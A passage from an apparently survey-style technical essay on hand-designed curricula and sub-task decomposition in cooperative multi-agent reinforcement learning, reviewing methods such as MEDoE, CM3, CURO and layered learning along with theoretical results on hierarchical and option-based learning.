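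Adjusting the other two quantities did not help in football either. According to the paper, a team could do well if one agent learned to dodge the opponents and score while the rest defended on the rare occasions it was needed, so retaining what every agent had learned in the drills was of little value. This explanation is plausible but untested, since it comes from watching the trained teams, and the football ablations had only four runs per combination. It also suggests that plain fine-tuning's success in football depended less on a division of skills than the original idea of separate attack and defence drills implied.

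Fosong and colleagues recommend trying MEDoE where plain fine-tuning fails. The computation it needs grows only linearly with the number of agents, and it can be added to other actor-critic methods, which train a policy and a critic together. But in all three of their environments, the agents can observe everything. With partial observability, an attacker might not see the ball, and its classifier would have less information.

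### Other evidence from cooperative teams

The same two problems appear when a team learns first from recorded games and then from its own play. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline-to-Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained StarCraft teams this way with QMIX. They saved examples of the pre-trained team's play and tracked the values the team assigned to them. With existing methods, those values dropped rapidly once the team began to learn from its own play.

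Their remedy for the forgetting is to keep a frozen copy of the old value function. When the algorithm computes a training target for an action's value, it uses the larger of the usual target and the old estimate. A poor result during early exploration therefore can't immediately erase a value already learned. The algorithm gradually reduces the copy's influence, because an old estimate that is too high would otherwise keep the team choosing a bad action.

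Zhong and colleagues divide each agent's exploration rate, its chance of acting at random, by the number of agents. If five agents each explored half the time, at least two would act randomly at once in 81 per cent of steps. Dividing the rate by five means each agent explores one time in ten, and two or more act randomly together in only 8 per cent of steps. Agents then mostly learn what happens when one of them changes its behaviour and the others act as trained.

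In a hard battle of six units against eight, starting from one set of recorded games, the combined method reached a median win rate of 71 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the best rival and 32 per cent for QMIX trained from scratch. On one of the other tasks, the closest rival did slightly better, winning 71 per cent of games to the method's 69 per cent. These comparisons also leave out the work of producing the recorded games.

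If only about one agent explores at a time, the team will rarely escape an inferior equilibrium like those in the climbing game, because no single agent can improve the result by changing its action alone. Limiting exploration this way makes most sense when the old policies are already close to a good joint policy. MEDoE is more flexible, since several agents can explore together if none of them recognises the situation.

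*MEAL* (Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2025) studied forgetting more broadly, in continual learning, where agents face one task after another. It trained Overcooked teams on sequences of randomly generated kitchens. On a scale from 0 (no forgetting) to 1 (complete loss), plain fine-tuning scored 0.70 on the easiest kitchens. Several methods for preventing forgetting brought the score close to zero, including PackNet, which reserves part of the network for each task and then freezes it.

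Larger teams sometimes forgot much more. On medium-difficulty kitchens, with a method that discourages changes to important network weights, forgetting was 0.06 with two agents, 0.10 with three, 0.82 with four and 0.69 with five. The drop at five agents and the much gentler rise on easy kitchens show that the number of agents is not the only factor. Tomilin and colleagues also ran a test that changed the partners instead of the kitchen. One agent learned to work with eight fixed partners in turn, and under plain fine-tuning it forgot sharply whenever a new partner arrived.

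A curriculum has a narrower aim than continual learning. Earlier training only has to help with the next task, since a team that plays football well does not need to stay good at the drills. *MEAL* reports less encouraging results on this measure. On the easiest kitchens, seven of the eight methods learned new kitchens more slowly, on average, than an untrained team would have. The eighth was very slightly faster but forgot a good deal. The earlier kitchens were not chosen to prepare the team for the later ones, so these results do not test a designed curriculum, but they do show that remembering old tasks and learning a new one faster are different things.

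The most successful protective methods in *MEAL* also had help that a merged team lacks, because the agents knew which kitchen they were in and used a separate output layer for each one. Without those layers, performance fell to about a third for the three methods tested. In a football match, agents are not told when the defence drill applies, and MEDoE's classifiers can be seen as an attempt to work this out from the observations.

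Changing the size of the team can be enough to stop skills from transferring. In *Continual Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzi, Hendawy and colleagues (2026) trained agents to move into formations described by a graph, using a shared network designed to accept teams of any size. Without further training, agents trained in teams of three solved none of the five-agent formations, and agents trained in teams of five solved the three-agent formations less than 2 per cent of the time. When the network learned both tasks in sequence, it mastered the second and completely forgot the first, in either order.

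Marzi and colleagues' remedy, FROG, freezes the part of the network that interprets the graph after the first task and keeps training the part that chooses actions. Freezing generally reduced forgetting when combined with other protective methods. However, when the sequence started with the three-agent task and added agents from there, freezing made later tasks harder to learn with two of those methods. Marzi and colleagues attribute this to the first task requiring the least coordination. This is a problem for a curriculum, which usually starts with its simplest task, because what the network learns there may be worth keeping but too limited for learning later tasks.

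### Handing over from one sub-task to the next

A different problem arises when sub-tasks happen in sequence, because one agent can complete its part in a way that prevents the next agent from completing its own. Erskine and Lehnert (2022), in *Developing cooperative policies for multi-stage reinforcement learning tasks*, give the example of cutting a cake. A robot that has learned to grasp a knife may pick it up by the blade, which works for passing it to someone but not for cutting.

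The method they use goes back to Erskine and Lehnert (2020), in *Developing cooperative policies for multi-stage tasks*, which introduced Cooperative Soft Actor Critic. It extends soft actor-critic, a standard method that trains a critic and a policy and also rewards randomness in the policy. Each sub-task has its own policy and critic, and control passes to the next policy when a sub-task ends. Every policy except the last learns to choose actions that score well on a mixture of two critics:

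η × *Q̂*(own sub-task) + (1 − η) × *Q̂*(next sub-task).

The cooperative ratio η ranges from 0 to 1. At 1 the policy is optimized only for its own sub-task, and at 0 only for the next. The hats indicate that the algorithm rescales each critic's values to run from 0 to 1 within each batch of experience, so that the critic with larger values doesn't dominate. The next sub-task's critic must also train on experience from the current sub-task, because it would otherwise have no basis for evaluating the actions taken there.

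The main test is a maze of consecutive rooms. Each room has two exits, and one leads to a dead end in the next room. The reward in a room depends only on how far across it the agent has travelled, so the quickest way to finish one room can leave the agent at a dead end in the next. In a second test, a robot arm must grasp a peg and insert it into a hole. The peg won't fit if the arm has grasped it by its thin section. The 2022 paper reported the following success rates, with the cooperative ratio that worked best in each case.

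| Task | Cooperative policies | Separate selfish policies | One agent for the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 100% (η = 0.1 to 0.3) | 54% | 100% |
| Three rooms | 62% (η = 0.1) | 20% | 0% |
| Four rooms | 79% (η = 0.9) | 14% | 0% |
| Peg in hole | 40% (η = 0.9) | 13% | 11% |

In the two-room maze, the selfish policies did well at first because they sometimes took the longer route by accident. With more training, they got worse as they perfected the short route into the dead end. Training each sub-task until performance levels off, as Fosong and colleagues did, could add to this problem.

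Repairing the hand-over between sub-tasks afterwards was less effective in the longer mazes. Erskine and Lehnert tried an existing method that adds policies to move the agent from where one sub-task ends to a good starting point for the next. It succeeded in 50 per cent of attempts in three-room mazes and 40 per cent in four-room mazes, because an agent in a dead end was often too far from the right door.

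The cooperative results depend heavily on the ratio. Ratios from 0.1 to 0.6 never succeeded in the four-room maze, although 0.1 was the best choice in the three-room maze. Values near the middle did badly in all the mazes, apparently because the policy could not settle on either door. The figures in the table are the best of nine settings, whereas the alternatives had no such parameter to tune, and applying the method to a new task would require a similar search. Giving each policy its own ratio raised success in the three-room maze to 78 per cent, but multiplies the number of combinations to try.

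Cooperative Soft Actor Critic gives up some of the independence that makes sub-tasks useful. Its policies train together on the whole sequence, so one group could not perfect grasping while another worked separately on insertion. In both papers, only one policy acts at a time, which avoids the problem of several teammates exploring at once. Each policy also accounts for only one sub-task beyond its own. Erskine and Lehnert acknowledge that the method will still fail if an early choice matters two stages later but doesn't affect the value estimated by the critic in between.

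## Curricula designed by hand and what the designer must know

MEDoE and Cooperative Soft Actor Critic both assume that somebody has already chosen the sub-tasks. For each stage of a curriculum, that person has to decide:

- which agents train, and what they practise;
- where practice starts, such as the speed and angle of an approaching ball;
- what earns a reward;
- when to move on to the next stage;
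- what to carry over from earlier training, and whether the agents may still change it;
- how the agents' networks handle anything new that they have to observe.

These decisions require knowledge of the target task and often of the learning algorithm. Most hand-made curricula change one main thing between stages: the skill agents practise, the presence of teammates, the number of agents or the reward.

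### From single skills to whole games

Peter Stone and Manuela Veloso developed layered learning in the late 1990s for simulated robot football. A designer splits the task into layers, and a learning algorithm learns them one at a time from the bottom up. Each finished layer stays fixed and helps train the next. In Stone's football team, a neural network first learned to intercept the ball. Players with this skill then helped train a second layer, which predicted whether a pass would succeed. Its predictions became inputs for a third layer, which chose where to pass. *Evolving Soccer Keepaway Players through Task Decomposition* (Whiteson, Kohl and colleagues, 2005) lists the principles of the approach, one of which is that the decomposition "is given".

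They then tested how much of this help a team needs. In keepaway, three keepers pass a ball around inside a circle while a taker tries to steal it, and the keepers score a point for each completed pass. All three use the same controller, which is trained by neuroevolution, an algorithm that scores many candidate networks, then recombines and mutates the best. The designers divided the keeper's job into four skills, each with its own small network and training task.

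| Skill | Practice | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | A ball rolls towards the player at various angles and speeds | Touching it quickly |
| Pass | The player intercepts a ball and kicks it at a randomly chosen angle | Accurate direction |
| Judge passes | The player chooses between two teammates, with a taker nearby | Successful passes in 50 attempts |
| Get open | Full games of keepaway | Completed passes |

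They also wrote a decision tree that picks the skill to use. A keeper near the ball passes to the safer teammate. A keeper about to receive a pass intercepts the ball, and any other keeper tries to get open.

Whiteson and colleagues compared layered learning with three alternatives. In the simplest, one network learned the whole game. In coevolution, the four skill networks learned together in full games, without drills. In concurrent layered learning, the first three skills started with their drills but could keep changing once the players moved to full games. The taker began at 10 per cent of the keepers' speed and sped up by 5 percentage points whenever the keepers averaged more than two completed passes per game. Each method had seven runs.

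The single network never progressed beyond the slowest taker. With the decision tree, coevolution and concurrent layered learning both progressed to a taker at full speed, but ordinary layered learning did not. Its interceptor had learned to reach the ball as fast as possible, because the drill rewarded nothing else, and freezing the skill meant that later training could not correct this. The coevolved interceptor learned to approach from an angle, which took longer but left the keeper better placed for the next pass.

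The ranking changed when the researchers removed the decision tree and trained a fifth network to decide when to use each skill. Coevolution now did little better than the single network. Concurrent layered learning did best, and was the only method to beat a simple hand-written player. This version also required the designers to invent a separate drill for getting open, because the old one relied on the decision tree. Whiteson and colleagues conclude that the right amount of human help depends on the difficulty of the task. Their results also suggest that one kind of help can replace another, since the drills mattered much more when nobody had written the high-level strategy.

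The comparison does not count the 200 to 325 extra generations that the drills required, although most of these ran far faster than full games. It also measures the designers' help only by which components they supplied, not by how many hours they spent on them.

*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021) used a similar progression for a much harder problem. Two teams of two humanoids play 45-second matches, and each player sets target positions for 56 joints every 30 milliseconds. The basic reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so a beginner would have to learn to stand, run and kick before it could learn much about football from this reward.

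Training therefore starts with imitating human movement. The researchers recorded about an hour and 45 minutes of motion capture from scripted football scenes and cut it into clips of four to eight seconds. A separate policy learned to imitate each clip, and further training merged these policies into one controller, which converts 60 numbers representing an intended movement into joint commands. The controller then stays fixed, so even a player acting at random moves fairly naturally.

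The second stage consists of four drills for one player: following a moving target, dribbling a ball alongside a moving target, scoring within three touches, and kicking a ball to a distant target within two to six seconds. The resulting policies can't be used directly in a match, because most of them need a target as input and a match has none. For each drill, Liu and colleagues therefore trained a second policy to copy the first without that input. They also removed the goal from the inputs to the copy of the shooting policy, so that it would learn to kick in general.

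In the third stage, players learn from full matches, with a penalty for moving too far from what they learned in the drills. Like the penalty in MEDoE, it is a KL divergence, but it compares the player's policy π with a weighted mixture of all four drill policies:

KL(π ‖ β₁μ₁ + β₂μ₂ + β₃μ₃ + β₄μ₄),

where μ₁ to μ₄ are the drill policies and the weights β₁ to β₄ add up to 1. Drill policy *i* contributes a share βᵢ of the mixture, so the penalty can never exceed KL(π ‖ μᵢ) − ln βᵢ. With equal weights, a player that dribbles exactly as it did in the drill pays at most ln 4, or about 1.4, per step, however little dribbling resembles shooting. The player can therefore switch between skills as the match requires, without a classifier to identify the situation.

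None of the four drills involves a teammate, so these players had to learn all their teamwork in full matches. In the attack and defence drills of five-a-side football, by contrast, small groups practised together. According to Liu and colleagues, the players in the full matches began by playing individually and later learned to pass, defend and move into space. The designers chose the recordings, the drills, several extra rewards for each drill and what each copied policy could observe. They left some of the tuning to population-based training, which replaces weaker learners with modified copies of stronger ones and adjusts the weights of the extra rewards during training.

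### Alone first, then together

*CM3* (Yang, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2018) separates learning to act from learning to cooperate. Each agent has its own goal, such as the lane a car must reach, and the team tries to maximise the sum of the agents' rewards. In the first stage, one agent learns alone to reach any of the goals. In the second, all the agents start with copies of its networks and train together. A new part of each network processes observations of the other agents and feeds into the part trained in the first stage.

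The reasoning is that agents that can't make progress towards their goals rarely get into situations where they need to cooperate. Suppose two agents stand at opposite ends of the middle row of a grid four cells long and three cells high, and have to swap places. One must step aside and later step back, which takes eight correct moves between them. If they choose among four directions at random, they succeed about once in 33,000 attempts, counting both choices of who steps aside. If each agent heads for its goal half the time and moves at random otherwise, they succeed about once in 540. (The paper gives a more generous figure of about one in 100, because its formula does not require the random sidesteps to go in the right direction.)

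In a navigation task, after a first stage of 1,000 episodes, CM3 reached its final performance more than 15,000 episodes sooner than independent actor-critic, in which each agent trains its own policy and critic. In a version of checkers, one agent earns 1 point for each red square it collects and loses half a point for each yellow one, and the rewards are reversed for its partner. Each agent therefore needs the other to clear its path. After 5,000 episodes of solo practice, CM3 found the best solution about 10,000 episodes sooner than COMA and QMIX. These comparisons include the solo episodes. In a task where two cars had to change lanes around each other, CM3 and QMIX did about equally well. All these results come from only three runs per method.

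CM3 also includes a new approach to credit assignment, so its advantage over other algorithms doesn't show what the curriculum contributed. A better test was to train the same networks with the same learning rule but without the solo stage. Without it, the networks learned more slowly and less reliably.

The designer needs to know each agent's goal and be able to remove the other agents from the simulator, along with every rule and reward that depends on them. Yang and colleagues say this is possible in almost all commonly used cooperative environments. It works naturally for traffic, since a car can change lanes on an empty road, but less so for a box that takes two agents to push, where the designer has to invent a solo version of the task.

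*Solving Collaborative Dec-POMDPs with Deep Reinforcement Learning Heuristics* (Soffair, 2022) uses a single-agent policy to guide team training, with mixed success. The method first solves a single-agent version of the task. During team training, each agent takes an action from this solo policy with a fixed probability and otherwise follows the policy it is learning. The method converged within 600,000 steps on four versions of a two-agent box-pushing task. Of the five other algorithms tested, only QMIX converged on any of the four, and it took 800,000 steps.

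In a predator-prey task on an even smaller grid, QMIX and three other algorithms converged within 200,000 steps, but Soffair's method didn't converge. It also took twice as long as QMIX on two versions of a rock-collecting task. Soffair suggests that the method helps only where cooperation is complex. That explanation is tentative because the experiments used five runs on very small grids, but the results show that solo practice can hinder learning.

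### Adding agents

In *Learning Transferable Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Teams*, Agarwal, Kumar and Sycara (2019) first train a team of three agents until it succeeds in 85 per cent of attempts. Training then continues from the learned policy with five agents, then seven, and finally ten. The main test is coverage, in which each agent must reach a different landmark, with no landmarks assigned in advance. There is one landmark per agent, so a larger team also has more to observe.

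The agents share one network, which uses an attention mechanism to combine any number of landmarks or messages into a summary of fixed size. The obvious alternative is a fixed list with room for ten landmarks and zeros in the empty places. These are the success rates in coverage when agents could communicate only with others nearby:

| Network input | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
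| Fixed list with zeros | 90% | 0% | – | – |
| Summary of landmarks | 91% | 96% | 81% | 85% |

The curriculum was the same in both cases, but it failed with the fixed list as soon as the team grew. A designer who chose sensible team sizes but an unsuitable network could easily have concluded that the curriculum didn't work.

Without a curriculum, a team of six succeeded in only 5 per cent of attempts at the same task, but when agents could communicate at any distance, six agents trained from scratch succeeded in 93 per cent. They succeeded every time in the other two tasks, which were to form a regular polygon around a landmark and to spread out evenly along a line. The evidence for the curriculum therefore comes mainly from one task with limited communication. Agarwal and colleagues also did not report results for ten agents trained from scratch, so they compared ten agents trained with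 a curriculum to six trained without one.

How many agents a designer can add at once depends on the task. When a team of seven used the policy learned by five agents with limited communication, without further training, it succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts at the coverage task, 30 per cent at polygons and 16 per cent at lines. An extra agent in the coverage task mostly needs to find the extra landmark, whereas adding an agent to a polygon changes every agent's position. In Marzi and colleagues' experiments, agents trained in threes never completed a five-agent formation.

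Two methods from 2020, DyMA-CL and Evolutionary Population Curriculum, also train small teams before large ones. In all these methods, the original agents keep learning as the team grows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* instead keeps those agents' policies fixed while each newcomer learns from scratch. Its robots carry pellets through a narrow tunnel, where they can easily block each other. They read a virtual map of "pheromones" that record where other robots have been and what they were doing.

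With the pheromones and the curriculum, eight robots delivered 110 pellets per episode. MAPPO delivered 99 with two robots but only 2 with eight. Four robots trained with the new method had already delivered 115, so the benefit at eight is that the robots avoid jams, not that they move more pellets. Some of the robots added later learned to stay out of the tunnel and do almost nothing, and the work was shared less evenly with the curriculum than without it. Staying out is a sensible response to a crowded tunnel, but a newcomer may also have few other options when its partners' behavior is fixed.

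A separate comparison for teams of up to five robots shows some effect of the curriculum itself. Pheromones alone were enough for four robots, but a team of five still got stuck until the researchers added the curriculum. Because the comparison stops at five, it does not show how much of the eight-robot result comes from the curriculum. Training one robot from scratch took about twelve hours, and the researchers acknowledge that the curriculum's training time grows in proportion to the size of the team.

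### Removing a penalty, then restoring it

A designer can also keep the agents and rules the same and change only the reward, as Shi and colleagues do in *CURO*. In their predator-prey task, the penalty for grabbing prey alone discourages untrained predators from grabbing at all. If they train first without the penalty, the team can learn to grab together before failed attempts are penalized.

The procedure first trains the team on the target task, where it is expected to fail. The designer then lists versions of the reward from the smallest penalty to the largest. The team trains on the first version until its performance levels off, then returns to the target task. If it still does not substantially outperform the original team, it trains on the next version and returns to the target task again. Performance on the target task shows whether the practice was useful, but each check requires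 another full round of training.

With QMIX, the team also keeps its stored experience when the reward changes. Otherwise, the many failures early in the target task could quickly overwrite what it had learned. The stored rewards are slightly wrong, because a failed grab used to carry no penalty, but new experience gradually replaces them. When Shi and colleagues discarded the stored experience, the team did worse in both predator-prey tasks they tested.

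The harder of these tasks has 16 predators, and at least three must grab a prey at the same time to capture it. The team earns a reward of 10 for a capture and loses 2 if a predator grabs a prey alone. QMIX with the curriculum solved the task, while ordinary QMIX and two more flexible value-based methods, WQMIX and QPLEX, learned nothing useful. In four StarCraft battles, QMIX with the curriculum reached win rates close to 100 per cent, WQMIX succeeded in one battle, and ordinary QMIX and QPLEX failed in all four. Each method had five runs.

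The StarCraft result is less impressive than it looks, because the team could probably win before it trained on the target task. Shi and colleagues made this harder target by adding a penalty for losing units to the standard battles, and used the standard version as the sub-task. Earlier work had shown that QMIX can win almost all of the standard battles. Training on the target did help, as the team lost fewer units or took less damage than a team trained only on the standard version.

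In these tests, one stage without a penalty was enough. The right stages can also depend on the learning algorithm, as an experiment with a simulated walking robot shows. Several agents controlled the robot's joints, and the target task multiplied the penalty for moving backwards by 100. HAPPO, a policy gradient method, could go straight from the ordinary penalty to the target, but HATRPO, another policy gradient method, first needed an intermediate stage with the penalty multiplied by 30.

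CURO requires the reward to contain a separate penalty for failed coordination, and Shi and colleagues describe this requirement as its main limitation. If a team receives no reward until it succeeds, there is no penalty to remove.

### How much depends on the designer's choices

Researchers who design a curriculum by hand rarely test more than one order of tasks or one rule for moving on. Whiteson and colleagues tried one order of drills and one rule for when to unfreeze the skills. Agarwal and colleagues used one sequence of team sizes and one threshold. The number of training updates in their last two stages hints that the timing matters.

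| Task and communication | Updates with 7 agents | Updates with 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, unlimited | 1,000 | 200 |
| Coverage, limited | 50 | 3,250 |
| Polygon, unlimited | 300 | 100 |
| Polygon, limited | 200 | 3,100 |
| Line, unlimited | 150 | 700 |
| Line, limited | 3,450 | 350 |

In the three cases where the seven-agent stage lasted 200 updates or fewer, the ten-agent stage needed at least 700. In the other three cases, the ten-agent stage needed at most 350. Leaving a stage early may just postpone training to the next one, but these are only six cases, and nobody varied the threshold deliberately. A higher threshold is also not always safer, since Erskine and Lehnert's selfish policies got worse at the whole maze as they perfected their behavior in their own rooms.

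People still design the training stages by hand for some of the most capable systems. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained drones to race each other. The drones compete, but they share a problem with cooperative teams because each must learn both to fly and to avoid the others. As in CM3, a drone first learns as if it were alone, with opponents that it can neither see nor hit until a later stage. The gates start at twice their normal size and gradually shrink. At first, 5 per cent of practice races begin at the starting line and most of the others begin elsewhere on the track. By the end, 95 per cent begin at the line.

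In races between three of these drones and a five-time Swiss champion, the drones completed 92 per cent of the course on average and the champion 58 per cent. Part of the drones' training adjusted automatically. Three-quarters of the time, a drone faced earlier versions of itself, more often recent ones, so its opponents improved as it did. The rest of its opponents came from a fixed pool of 20 policies the researchers had trained in other ways. Geles and colleagues tested the choice of opponents in 64,000 simulated races and found that the fixed pool made the drones more likely to finish. Their main comparisons did not vary the hand-written stages, so they don't show how much the drones' success depended on those stages.

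## What makes a sub-task useful, and why good ones are hard to find

A drill can look sensible and still waste training time. The total step count that Fosong and colleagues use, Total(C), gives a way to measure how much a curriculum C saves:

saving(C) = (steps needed from scratch) − Total(C),

where both terms count the steps needed to reach the same return. A single sub-task is useful if leaving it out of the curriculum would raise the total.

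The saving depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task, as in Overcooked, where QMIX without drills beat IPPO with them.

Sub-tasks save little training on some target tasks. In *Towards Skilled Population Curriculum for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), training IPPO directly on a simple task with 16 agents worked about as well as using a method that builds a curriculum automatically, so a large team alone does not make sub-tasks worthwhile. In five-a-side football, by contrast, neither IPPO nor QMIX performed well without a curriculum.

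### A good division and a bad one

Suppose four agents with four actions each must open a door and then lift a crate behind it. Each stage takes one step and succeeds with only one of the 256 joint actions. If the team gets a reward only for lifting the crate, random play needs 256 × 256 = 65,536 attempts on average to earn it once.

If the team also gets a reward for opening the door, and can practise lifting with the door already open, it needs about 256 attempts for each stage, or 512 in all. A third stage of the same kind would bring the total to 768, compared with 16.8 million from scratch. Each extra stage adds about 256 attempts with sub-tasks, but multiplies the number of attempts by about 256 without them. These figures cover only the attempts before the first success, and the team needs more practice to make the behaviour reliable.

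This works only if the door in the drill opens the same way as the real one. Suppose it doesn't, and each agent leaves the drill choosing its learned action 91 per cent of the time and each of the other three 3 per cent. If all four learned actions are wrong for the real door, the team will open it about once in 1.2 million attempts, compared with once in 256 for an untrained team. The drill has used up training steps and made the target task harder. Further training may weaken the habit, but it will use up more steps.

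A sub-task can still help if it teaches some wrong actions. If only one agent has learned the wrong action, the team opens the door about once in 44 attempts. With two wrong actions, the team opens it once in 1,300 attempts, which is worse than with no practice.

A bad division does permanent damage if the agents have to keep using what they learned. The theory of this case uses options, which are actions that last for several steps. An option consists of a policy, the states where the agent may start following it, and a rule for when to stop. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) restates a theorem by Fruit and Lazaric about an agent that chooses only among a fixed set of options. Its regret, meaning the reward it misses compared with the best possible policy, has two parts:

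regret in the task = regret in learning to choose options + *T* × (*V*\* − *V*\*_options).

Here *T* is the number of steps, *V*\* is the best average reward per step, and *V*\*_options is the best achievable using only the options. Learning to choose options is usually faster because there are fewer decisions to make. But if the options exclude the best policy, the second part grows for as long as the agent acts. The frozen interception skill in Whiteson and colleagues' keepaway experiment caused a loss of this kind. Fine-tuning the skills gives a team a chance to remove this loss.

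### When theory predicts a saving

*Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) makes the clearest theoretical case for a curriculum. It studies a single agent learning a task with *S* states by a basic policy gradient method. Earlier analysis had shown that this method needs a manageable amount of training if it starts close to the best policy, but from an arbitrary start, the bound on the number of updates is on the order of *S* to the power 2*S*³. For ten states, that is a 1 followed by 2,000 zeros.

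A curriculum can keep the agent close to the best policy throughout. Li and colleagues' method, ROLLIN, begins each task with the policy from the previous one and starts some episodes in states that policy tends to visit. With *K* tasks after the first, it needs on the order of *KS* updates, each using about *S*³ samples.

The assumptions are strong. Only the reward may change between tasks, the agent must start with a nearly optimal policy for the first task, and someone has to supply the curriculum. Neighbouring tasks must also differ by no more than about 1/*S*², where *S* is the number of states, so for a fixed distance between the first and last tasks, the number of tasks must grow with *S*². The paper's own experiment used 17 tasks for a 144-state maze, where this scaling suggests roughly 20,000, up to a constant factor.

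The result also compares upper bounds, which limit how long training could take and don't show how long it does take. Methods that reward an agent for exploring already have polynomial bounds without a curriculum. When Li and colleagues trained simulated robots to move at a target speed, using a more practical algorithm and ten gradually increasing speeds, the benefit was small. These are the average returns after a million steps:

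| Robot | From scratch | Curriculum | Curriculum with ROLLIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 4,212 | 4,032 | 4,129 |
| Hopper | 3,073 | 3,386 | 3,422 |
| Humanoid | 2,764 | 3,017 | 3,174 |
| Ant | 4,278 | 4,249 | 4,473 |

Several of these differences could be due to chance, since each figure comes from only eight runs and the standard errors are between 89 and 238. However, an ant-like robot in a maze could not reach a distant goal at all without a curriculum.

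Another way to reduce training is to reuse the solution to one part of a task in other parts. *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wen, Precup and colleagues, 2020) divides a task's states into sub-problems, such as the rooms of a building. *M* is the largest number of states in any sub-problem, including the states just outside its exits, and *K* is the number of different kinds of sub-problem. For a learner that knows this structure, *M*√*K* replaces the total number of states in the bound on regret.

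For example, a building with 100 rooms, each with 18 states inside and two exit states, has 1,800 states in total, and *M* is 20. If all the rooms are identical, *K* is 1 and the bound falls by a factor of 90. If they are all different, it still falls by a factor of nine, because each action can lead to at most 20 states. Fast planning also requires few exits, because the agent has to plan for the different values that leaving by each exit might have.

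Wen and colleagues assume that the learner knows where the sub-problems are and which are identical. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, objected that learners generally don't know this in practice. The sub-problems must also repeat exactly, and exact repetition is harder to find in a team. If what happens in a room depends on where an agent's teammates are, 100 identical rooms may not all be the same sub-problem.

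Jonsson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification*, give two conditions under which it is provably efficient to learn the sub-tasks and the choice between them at the same time. Roughly, a policy that is nearly optimal in its sub-task must end in nearly the same states as the optimal policy, and earn nearly the same reward in the full task. Erskine and Lehnert's maze does not meet the first condition, because two routes across a room can score almost equally well and end at different doors.

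When the conditions hold and the reward is sparse, the bound on the number of episodes falls by a factor equal to the number of high-level states, such as rooms, so by a factor of four in a four-room maze. The guarantee is for the best policy that fits the given hierarchy, which may not be the best policy for the task.

All these savings are reductions in upper bounds. *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves an actual gap between learning with and without a hierarchy, though only on tasks constructed to show it. Without the hierarchy, a learner's average regret grows at least as fast as 2 to the power *W*/2, while a learner with the hierarchy needs to plan at only two time steps, 0 and *W* + 1. The paper also constructs tasks that seem compatible with a hierarchy, but on which a learner that uses it must lose reward in proportion to episode length.

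### Choosing the best set is hard even with full knowledge

Even a designer who knew everything about a task might struggle to find the best way to divide it. In *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018) consider an agent that has a complete model of its environment and plans by value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from those of the states that can follow it. Options let values spread further in each round of updates. The problem is to find the smallest set of options that lets planning finish within a given number of rounds.

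Jinnai and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. They start from set cover, a standard hard problem of choosing the fewest subsets that together contain every element of a set. They turn each element into a state that has to reach its correct value in two rounds, and each subset into a state from which an option can jump to the goal. An option helps exactly the elements in its subset, so finding the fewest options means finding the smallest cover.

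Approximation is also hard. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, when actions have uncertain results, no efficient algorithm can do much better in the worst case than returning every candidate option. The paper's approximation algorithms take more computation than solving the original task, so they serve to check how good other methods' options are.

This theorem is about planning, and Jinnai and colleagues note that options that help planning may not help learning. A curriculum also needs only a good set of options, not an optimal one, and the theorem does not show whether a good set is easy to find in typical tasks.

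### What changes with a team

Some multi-agent results avoid the exponential growth in joint actions by restricting how agents affect each other. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Submodular Reward* (2026), the leading term of the regret bound grows only in proportion to the number of agents. The bound assumes that each agent's state changes independently of the others' actions and that the shared reward has diminishing returns, so an extra agent adds less when more agents are already contributing. A door that opens only when four agents act together breaks the second assumption, because the first three contribute nothing until the fourth joins them.

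Dividing a task by agent can also miss what the team needs to do together. *Scalable Multi-agent Covering Option Discovery based on Kronecker Graphs* (2023) gives a two-agent example where options found for each agent separately fail to connect all the team's joint states. Searching for joint options instead is difficult because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. According to Steleac and Sridharan (2025), in *Inter-Agent Relative Representations for Multi-Agent Option Discovery*, existing methods often produce only loosely coordinated or independent behaviour as a result. None of these three papers gives conditions under which training sub-teams first would save steps.

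### Necessary steps that earn no reward

In the crate example, opening the door is essential but earns no reward by itself. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (Molinghen and Lenaerts, 2025) studies tasks with this property. It represents a task as a graph whose edges are the possible moves between states. A bottleneck is a smallest set of edges that separates the starting states from the goal, so the team must cross at least one of these edges to succeed. The bottleneck has zero-incentive dynamics if none of its edges earns more than the ordinary reward, which is usually zero.

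Their main test is a grid with four agents and three coloured lasers. An agent can safely block a beam of its own colour so that others can pass, but dies if it enters a beam of another colour. Collecting a gem or reaching an exit earns 1 point, but getting past a laser earns none. A death subtracts 1 point and ends the episode.

Molinghen and Lenaerts trained five methods for 4 million steps, with 16 runs each. Two of the methods look for subgoals. MASER picks them from stored experience using estimates of future reward, and HAVEN has a high-level policy that assigns them. Neither outperformed VDN, a simpler relative of QMIX that adds up the agents' values. When the researchers added a reward for crossing lasers, in a form that leaves the best policy unchanged, all five methods solved the task.

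Molinghen and Lenaerts suspect that MASER and HAVEN can find subgoals only where rewards already point to them. The experiment fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, because the extra reward also let VDN succeed, and VDN doesn't look for subgoals. The experiment does show that knowing which steps to reward was enough to solve this task, and that MASER and HAVEN did not identify those steps.

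The reward also has to come soon after the step. On a smaller map with two lasers, the researchers delayed the extra reward by zero to four time steps and trained VDN 30 times for each delay. The shorter the delay, the better the policy, even though the number of rewards was the same.

Some other methods try to find the missing steps by comparing successful episodes with failures, but a team that never succeeds has nothing to compare. Another method searches for bottlenecks in a graph of the states visited so far. Molinghen and Lenaerts tried this on a simple map with one obvious bottleneck. It worked well with one agent and less clearly with two, but it did not find the bottleneck with three. Computing time grew exponentially with the number of agents, and the agents rarely returned to the same joint state.

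### The cost of searching

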